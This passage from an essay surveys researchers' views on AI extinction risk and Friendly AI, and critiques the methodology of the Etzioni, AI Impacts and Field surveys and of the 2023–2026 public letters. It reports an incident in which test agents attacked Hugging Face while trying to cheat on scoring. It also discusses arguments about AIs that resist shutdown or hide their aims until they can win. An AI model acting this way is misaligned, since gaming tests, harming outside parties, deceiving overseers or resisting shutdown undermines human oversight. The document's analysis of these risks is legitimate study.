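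GiveWell was therefore unsure whether the signatories thought losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. If they did, GiveWell saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, that was also a reason for concern, because the people best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so. This reasoning is reasonable, but it means the signatures would have raised GiveWell's concern in either case, and only a considered public rejection of the argument would have lowered it.

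Work on the problem was growing by then. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates both the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI to 2016.

### Two lists of experts

In May 2015 Ramez Naam pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. Naam wasn't one either, though he had managed some. He quoted four researchers who were unworried. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy, since a smart computer need not create its own goals. Michael Littman called the idea of computers suddenly turning on people unrealistic. The other two were Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu. Naam added that nobody would buy a self-driving car that had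 opinions about where to go.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered the same month with his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He included only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. Ten were contemporaries, including Russell, Omohundro, Legg, Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. He also named Good and Alan Turing, who had written that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

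Legg and Russell clearly thought the danger called for preparation. Others qualified because they expected a singularity, whatever they thought of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to end human domination and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Sutton wanted social, legal and political arrangements for living with machines that would not be under human control, and warned that "superintelligent slaves" would become adversaries. His position is closer to an argument against Friendly AI than for it. Schmidhuber called Russell's concerns reasonable, but he had told Kruel that all attempts at friendliness seemed doomed.

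Alexander's list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher takes the risk seriously, since one counterexample is enough. Neither list shows how common its view was, because each man picked people who held it.

Alexander also argued that the two sides hardly disagreed. Both thought human-level AI was a long way off, opposed a ban on AI research, and thought a few bright people should start on the problem. LeCun, the best-known sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for thought and precautionary measures, though there was plenty of time. Horvitz had said the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small.

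This works if "some effort" means a handful of people, but it leaves out a disagreement about what happens if they fail. LeCun's view that there is plenty of time is reassuring only if people will recognise the danger in time to act. Alexander saw this, and thought the remaining differences depended mostly on whether a hard takeoff was likely. He saw little sign that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject had understood that possibility.

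### Etzioni's question

Etzioni tried to replace lists with a count. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for sustained contributions to AI. The only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom.

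| Answer | Share | Number of fellows | What it implies about friendly design |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | Nothing |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | Nothing |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | Nothing |
| Never | 25% | 20 | There will be no superintelligence to design |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that definition 92.5% of the fellows did not foresee superintelligence.

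Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell, one of the 80 respondents, had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Bostrom himself expected human-level AI later than the experts he had surveyed did. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

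They also argued that Müller and Bostrom had asked the right question and got a worrying answer, since more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They said Etzioni's dates were consistent with the earlier ones. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that their more detailed comparison had found the two surveys similar, though Dafoe was a research associate there and Bostrom was its director.

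Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point. An answer of "more than 25 years", like a date in Klein's poll, doesn't show whether the respondent fears AI or is hopeful about it. Alexander had noticed in 2015 that people who worried about AI didn't seem to expect it any sooner than people who weren't worried.

They overstated their case in places. They said the headline could as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable, but the survey had no option for "perhaps never", so a fellow who thought it merely likely would have had to pick a date. "More than half" of the most-cited authors could have been as few as 15 people.

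Etzioni's result is somewhat relevant to whether the work should start now, because a researcher who expects superintelligence in 80 years has more reason to wait than one who expects it in eight. But the argument also depends on how long the preparation would take, which Etzioni didn't ask. A better question would have been whether respondents agreed with his own objection that a clever machine need not have goals of its own. The 20 who said "never" are the most useful part of his data, since they rejected the first of the five claims.

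Etzioni responded by apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that all three of them wanted to judge the risk by data. Another group had already collected better data in a much longer survey, which it finished in June.

### What machine learning researchers said in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they left the survey's subject out of the invitation. They also paid every tenth respondent $250. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* lists two of the five organisers, Katja Grace and John Salvatier, under MIRI's name, but only on the closing page, which respondents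 saw after answering.

Each person received a random selection of the questions. Some read Russell's argument, including the passage about *n* variables, then said whether it pointed at an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem "today". A separate question was about AI safety research in general. Some percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? |
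|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem: 11% | Much less valuable: 22% | Much less: 5% |
| No, not an important problem: 19% | Less valuable: 41% | Less: 6% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem: 31% | As valuable: 28% | About the same: 41% |
| Yes, a very important problem: 34% | More valuable: 7% | More: 35% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field: 5% | Much more valuable: 1.4% | Much more: 12% |

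A third of respondents thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, 42% thought it was about as hard and 26% thought it was easier. "Impossible" was not one of the answer options.

These questions address the dispute much more directly than Michie's or Etzioni's, because they separate whether there is a problem from whether to work on it now. Seventy per cent thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% must have given both answers (70 + 63 − 100 = 33).

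Some of them probably held the "premature" position. Others may have thought the problem moderately important but ranked it below other problems, whatever the date. Among the 39% who called it very important or more, the overlap could be as small as 2%. Still others may have thought that enough people were already working on the problem, even if they were few. A question about how valuable the work would be in twenty years would have separated these groups.

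The 47% who wanted more safety research were not all asking for work on Friendly AI. The questionnaire's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to understand, verifying software, and policy research on "how to maximize the public benefits of AI", all of which an opponent of Yudkowsky could want more of.

The format may also have favored Russell's argument, because respondents read it without a counter-argument and knew that a famous colleague had made it. The answer options were as lopsided as Kruel's scale for money, with three of the five beginning with "yes".

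### A 77-year difference in wording

The timeline questions show how much wording can matter. Most respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Because occupations are made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. Yet Grace and colleagues found that respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122.

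Before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them how much there was to automate. AI Impacts gives straight medians of 40 years for machines to do every task in one group and 50 years for the job of AI researcher alone in the other.

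Answers also depended on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. Those asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

So researchers did not have settled opinions about when such machines would arrive, and a newspaper could have reported either 2061 or 2138. Their answers on safety may not have the same problem, because wording affected questions that asked for a number of years or a probability, and most of the safety questions asked for a judgement on a scale. But each safety question had only one wording, so we can't tell how stable the answers were. Keeping the same wording let later researchers look for changes over time, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) did with almost identical questions.

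A more common weakness is the low response rate. Even if all 352 respondents had answered the question about priorities, the share of the 1,634 people contacted who wanted more safety research could have been anywhere from about 10% to 89%. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare respondents with a random sample of those who had not replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field on average (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations. The researchers called such differences small and found that neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's timeline. This makes a large bias in the predicted dates less likely, but it doesn't show whether people who did not reply were more or less worried.

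### Agreeing without worrying

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, saw "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. Alexander thought this was half right. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that large minorities or small majorities of experts accepted the arguments, but very few considered the matter an emergency.

He tried to estimate how many experts should have been alarmed. He thought that half saw at least a 10% chance of such machines within ten years, 40% considered an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's argument. Multiplying these gave an estimated 14% who held all three views, but only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field.

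The first figure is too high. Respondents asked to name a date gave a median of 15 years for a 10% chance, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 1%. The multiplication also assumes that the three opinions are unrelated. The explosion question was about technology advancing more than ten times as fast, which could happen without machines suddenly far surpassing people. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years was only 10%. Alexander's general point still holds, since many people clearly agreed that there was a problem but preferred to work on something else.

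The economist Bryan Caplan explained how someone could do this. In March 2016 Yudkowsky challenged him to say which of four statements he denied, and Caplan answered them one by one:

1. **AIs are not automatically nice.** Caplan agreed, though he found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording, about orthogonality, too full of jargon to judge.
2. **An AI can harm people without hating them.** Yudkowsky's version said that a paperclip maximiser would seek resources and hide its real aims until it was nearly certain to win. Caplan agreed.
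3. **AIs might gain ability very quickly, or get very far ahead.** Caplan disagreed "in spirit". He thought Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky.
4. **Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.** Caplan disagreed. No species is automatically nice, he said, including ours.

Caplan thought the conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found even this premise plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. That frightened him no more than the un-nice governments that already existed. He added that he would be a little less worried if AI had a greater role in nuclear politics, which human error and passion had often made dangerous.

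Caplan's argument depends mostly on his third answer, that if AI improves slowly and no system gets far ahead, a machine that would use everyone's atoms can't take them. But his second answer makes it hard to say that only governments acting on purpose are dangerous. One of his readers pointed out that people could easily build a paperclip maximiser by accident. Slow progress would also give less protection than Caplan seems to assume, because he had agreed that the machine would hide its aims until it could win. His argument works only if other people or machines are still strong enough to stop it at that point.

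Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Caplan doubted that a paperclip maximiser would be dangerous, that it would get much smarter than people, or that anybody would build one by accident. If either of the first two doubts is right, Caplan would be safe even if somebody did build one by accident. The third is right only if engineers reliably avoid doing so.

Another reader gave each of the four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded there was probably nothing to worry about. The median respondent in the 2016 survey gave an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, a 5% chance. Grace acknowledged that this might only show that people are bad at using small probabilities, but she thought it especially notable when scientists see such a risk in their own field.

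## What researchers said from 2022 to 2026

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, so we can follow opinion over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest repeat, from October 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and offered $50 for a response. The earlier surveys had covered two of those venues. Of 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

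### The same questions seven years later

| Item | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important, or among the most important in AI | 39% | 54% |
| It is among the most important | 5% | 13% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | About a third | 57% |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does | 47% | 70% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
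| Median chance that machines far surpass people within two years of reaching human level | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2047 |

By 2023, more than half of the respondents thought that the mismatch Russell had described, between what people ask a machine for and what they want, was at least a very important problem. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Some probably thought it was too early to work on it. The rise in the third row suggests another reason. A researcher who thinks a problem is both very important and very hard may expect a year's work on it to achieve less than a year on an easier one.

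Researchers' support for more safety research grew mostly before 2022 and rose only slightly afterwards. Their forecasts of when the machines would arrive followed a different pattern. The forecast date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then became thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Expecting the machines sooner therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the growth in support. A growing belief in a hard takeoff doesn't seem to explain it either, since researchers' estimates of how quickly machines would pull ahead barely changed in seven years. More researchers seem to have accepted Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on the machines arriving early or improving suddenly.

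Individual researchers may not have changed their minds very much. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so about half had entered that area since the 2016 survey. Asking for "more" safety research also meant something different in 2023, because the field had grown considerably since 2016, when there was very little of it.

In 2023, half of those asked about safety research saw a definition that also mentioned reducing bias in AI models, but this made no detectable difference to their answers. As in 2016, the definition was so broad that many of the 70% may have wanted work on something other than a machine's goals.

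### One danger, two probabilities

In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts also asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It assigned different versions of the question to respondents at random.

| Chance that respondents estimated | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
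| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

The figures in the second row should be no higher than those in the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause human extinction. But the groups who read about losing control gave higher figures in both years. The two groups in 2023 had 1,321 and 661 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The words "inability to control" probably help people imagine how the disaster would happen, which makes it seem more likely.

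This is awkward because that version comes closest to the fear behind Friendly AI. Two samples of the same researchers in the same month gave figures of 5% and 10%, so people can quote whichever one suits their argument.

In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought human-level AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of those asked thought people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

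AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which took place in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech news site Smartmania, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 10% and their mean 18%. About a tenth of the people contacted took part.

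Opinion may have shifted only a little, even though the median was 10% rather than the usual 5%, because most people give round numbers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, had already said 10% or more. Once that share passes one half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. The mean was only slightly above most of the 2023 figures. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2026.

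### Do the surveys exaggerate the danger?

After the 2023 survey, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might have been biased towards alarm. This could easily happen if worried researchers were more likely to respond.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at questions left without answering any. They could see only three pages before they had to answer, and the third mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few can have quit because they objected to the later questions.

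Her best check looks at people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction, and their median estimate of its chance was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, so campaigners' answers can't account for the median.

But this also means that many of the people behind the 5% figure had barely considered the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when they had first seen examples of low-probability events. AI researchers are presumably better with numbers than the graduates. The researchers who had thought most about the risk gave higher figures,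 but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

Some people certainly refused because of their opinions. Grace estimated from a tiny informal poll that they might make up 10% of those who did not reply. If she is right, if all of them think the danger is negligible, and if the other nonrespondents resemble those who answered, the share who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance would fall only from 38% to about 35%. Without such assumptions, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

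Grace says people often claimed that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and she argues that the surveys disprove this. They do, and they would even if the true median were 2%. She does not claim that the figures are reliable forecasts.

### Tools, agents and ignorance

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 replies. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth worked in AI safety. Respondents rated nine statements, read a short text and then rated the statements again.

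People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI and that experts exaggerated the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view, and it is close to Russell Wallace's. Field contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, as Omohundro had argued.

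The two views overlap more than they seem to. Field linked two statements if the correlation between their answers was stronger than 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. This shows which opinions tend to go together, but it doesn't sort the 111 people into two groups. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

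Field also asked how well people knew various ideas from AI safety:

- **Instrumental convergence:** 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name.
- **Scalable oversight**, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors: 23% knew it well or fairly well.
- **Coherent extrapolated volition**, Yudkowsky's later proposal to give a machine the goals that humanity would have if it were wiser and better informed: 8% did.

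The sceptics tended to know less about the research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement.

His evidence for this is weak. The strongest correlation he reported between knowing one of these ideas and holding a "tool" belief was −0.30, which would account for only about 9% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry about the risks, could also produce a gap like this by themselves. Imagine 100 ordinary researchers, 20 of whom know some concept. Half of those who know it and half of those who don't call the risks overstated. Then add ten safety researchers who all know the concept and don't call the risks overstated. Among people who know it, the sceptical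 share drops from 50% to 33%, even though learning the concept has changed nobody's mind.

A sceptic could also use Field's reasoning to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know enough machine learning. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly technical tool in machine learning, were more likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, about as strong as those Field relied on.

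The reading test was a better way to find out whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism, and earlier surveys had not included one. Field gave each person one of four texts at random: an argument by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If people were sceptical mostly because they didn't know the arguments, Russell's explanation might be expected to make them less so. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no more than chance could explain. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and they had read for about five minutes. A course of several weeks might have more effect. Sceptics tend to be less familiar with the subject, but nobody has yet shown that this is why they are sceptical.

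In the sample, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most barely knew the argument for this.

### Universities and laboratories

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from top AI companies and academia in August and September 2025. The company researchers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion more seriously than the academics did. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. Goertzel expected in 2010 that there would be obvious signs of human-level AI before a takeoff, but if the systems are kept private, those signs might be obvious only to people inside the organisations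 that have them.

Some of the academics' caution is professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe? (2026)*, by an academic AI researcher, recalls a meeting less than a decade earlier that a young woman opened by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics disliked such questions because their predecessors had promised too much, and the field's reputation had suffered in the slumps known as AI winters. They had learned to value rigorous results over predictions. By November 2026 the researcher thought AI could already do so much that the subject no longer needed much speculation. If academics avoided the question out of habit, their silence was weak evidence that they thought the danger small.

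In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. Both of the top risks come largely from people using AI against other people, as Hibbard had feared in 2003, so experts do not necessarily worry most about the machine's goals.

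NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also reports a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless people introduce more safeguards, a figure apparently from the same study. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 10% is not comparable to estimates of human extinction, because it would include a computer failure that caused losses that large but killed nobody.

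### Continue, slow down or prohibit

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the most advanced systems. The statement doesn't specify what anyone should do, so people who wanted to outlaw AGI could sign it along with people who wanted to build it quickly and carefully.

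These differences were clear in the AI Impacts survey a few months later. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower progress, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress.

Two later statements were more specific. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies used a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" to ask for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao,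 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*).

The 2025 proposal requires scientists to agree that a superintelligence is safe before anyone builds one, while the 2026 proposal lets companies continue until somebody shows that the risks are growing too fast. The 2026 proposal depends on people noticing the danger in time, so anyone who believes that people couldn't fix a mistake afterwards has a strong reason to prefer the 2025 one.

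The argument intensified that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. According to NDTV, he said that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone but called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody, perhaps within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him.

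The wording of these estimates changed slightly as they spread. In the body of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. In the summary above it, the period becomes "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

People who agreed about the danger disagreed about what to do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on 12 September for slower development, and Altman said he was right. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, thought this was not enough. According to Smartmania, he said companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could each stop on their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and stays in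 his job because he believes his work lowers it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules for it, and to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist people's attempts to shut it down. A "correctable" sceptic might welcome this definition, because a machine that surpassed human cognition but could not resist being shut down would apparently remain legal. Yudkowsky would presumably doubt that anybody could tell such a machine from one that was waiting for a chance to resist. A poll of more than 1,300 likely voters found 68% in favour of the proposal, but it did not measure expert opinion.

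### Why signatures are not a poll

The 1,100 signatures on the July letter are impressive because the signers were asking for limits on their own employers. But we can't calculate what percentage signed, because we don't know how many people could have. To use two invented totals, 1,100 is 11% of 10,000 people but only about 2% of 50,000. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or agreed but preferred not to tell their managers. They also had no opposing letter to sign, whereas Michie's 1972 questionnaire let respondents choose "negligible".

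Whoever drafts a statement can make agreement look broader by wording it vaguely, because a vague sentence attracts people who would never vote for the same law. Canonizer's rules rewarded camps for doing this. The same famous people can also sign several statements, so three long lists may represent far fewer people than their combined length suggests.

Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. Twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories, including Irving and Nanda, spoke on camera for the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are overrepresented. One of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

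Signatures do have an advantage over an anonymous survey, because a reader can look up what Hinton or Irving has worked on and judge whether he is likely to know the subject.

The nearest thing to a count from the autumn of 2026 is a small survey that the website Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. It covered 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Almost 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping. If it is the same survey, more than a tenth wanted to stop altogether.

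Comparing this result with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023 doesn't establish that opinion has shifted, though it may well have after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked which speed would make people most hopeful, didn't offer the option of a stop, and had more than twenty times as many respondents. With 103 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even if the sample is random.

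### Those who are not alarmed

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is still the best-known sceptic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts his estimate of the danger, effectively zero, with the 99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety.

LeCun set out part of his reasoning in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that humans want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals who competed for rank. AI did not evolve that way, they reasoned, so however intelligent it becomes, it will not want to dominate anyone unless people design it to.

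Yudkowsky had made almost the same point in 2001 with his example of an AI that gets punched. That point doesn't address Omohundro's example of a chess robot, which resists being switched off even though it has no goal of ruling.

LeCun wants engineers to build machines that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within guardrails fixed in the design. He has named submission to humans and empathy as two of the most important guardrails. He is confident that ordinary engineering can do this gradually, with corrections along the way, as it made jet engines safe. So the most prominent opponent of the alarm about AI also believes that people must design it to be friendly. He thinks this will be fairly easy and that there is time to learn, partly because he does not expect today's language models to lead to human-level intelligence.

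Many researchers share that last doubt. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, although 22% thought it already existed. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. Only 4% said AGI was impossible, whereas a quarter of Etzioni's fellows and four in ten of the Dartmouth audience had said "never". The groups were answering different questions, but the "never" position seems to have lost most of its support.

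The July attack is relevant to LeCun's optimism. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Nobody had given them a desire for power. This is a fairly clear case of systems doing harm in pursuit of a dull goal, and the engineers responsible failed to prevent it. But the agents were not superintelligent, and outside investigators could work out what had gone wrong by reading their messages afterwards. LeCun could reasonably call this an accident that engineers can learn from, though his argument requires every serious accident to be like that until they have learned enough.

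Some of Field's respondents were not alarmed for other reasons. One wrote that language models have no intrinsic motivations or objectives. Another thought the pressing danger was instead "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### A kind master

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, objects to Friendly AI even if it works. *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2023) relies on an account of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit developed from the republican tradition. On this account, a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. To be free, people need to be safe from that power even when whoever holds it has a good character.

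A superintelligence would have such power over everyone. If its designers had succeeded, it would treat people well because of its own goals, but nobody could hold it accountable. Sparrow compares people in this position to the pets of kind owners. He concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all.

Sparrow's "no" is not listed among the five claims at the start, because he can accept all of them as far as they go. He rejects the assumption that success would be good. An advocate could answer that if freedom is part of what is good for humanity, a machine that takes it away is by definition not Friendly. But this answer supports Sparrow's view as much as the advocate's, because it would mean that nobody can build a Friendly superintelligence, however good its intentions, unless people keep some real power over it.

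A machine that people could always overrule would meet part of the objection. But whoever controlled the machine would then have the same power over everybody else, so Sparrow's worry about machines would become Hibbard's worry about governments and corporations. People have dealt with powerful governments through elections, courts and divided authority, but it is unclear whether any of these would work on something far more intelligent than people.

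People might also have to give up benefits to avoid such a master. Someone dying of cancer might accept the status of a well-treated pet in exchange for a cure, and Sparrow would need to explain why that person is wrong.

### The mailing list, thirty years on

Max More would probably side with the patient. He co-founded the Extropian movement, and much of this dispute began on its mailing list. He recently debated AGI with Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More on a panel held by Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation. More argued that ageing is already killing everyone, one at a time, and that AGI might end ageing. Goertzel made the same argument in 2010 on behalf of his grandmother.

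Vita-More doubted that anyone could align AI with human values when people are not aligned with each other. Her view is close to the "impossible" position, though she did not share Yudkowsky's certainty that the result would be fatal. Sandberg, whose view was between theirs, hoped that approximate safety might be achievable and good enough.

Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Friendly AI", has changed his position the most. As a teenager he was in a hurry to build a superintelligence. He now wants the world to stop trying to build one, because he believes that nobody knows how to make it friendly and that the first failure will kill everyone. He still thinks friendliness has to be designed, but he no longer expects anybody to finish the design in time.

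He and More disagree about how much delaying AGI would reduce the chance of extinction, which someone could at least try to estimate. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would save all of them from the day it arrived, an assumption very generous to More, a ten-year delay would allow 600 million deaths that AGI would have prevented, equal to 7.5% of the eight billion people now alive. Counting only those eight billion, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If AGI would save only half of those who die, the threshold would be 3.75 points. AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers how likely extinction is, but not how much a ten-year delay would reduce the chance.
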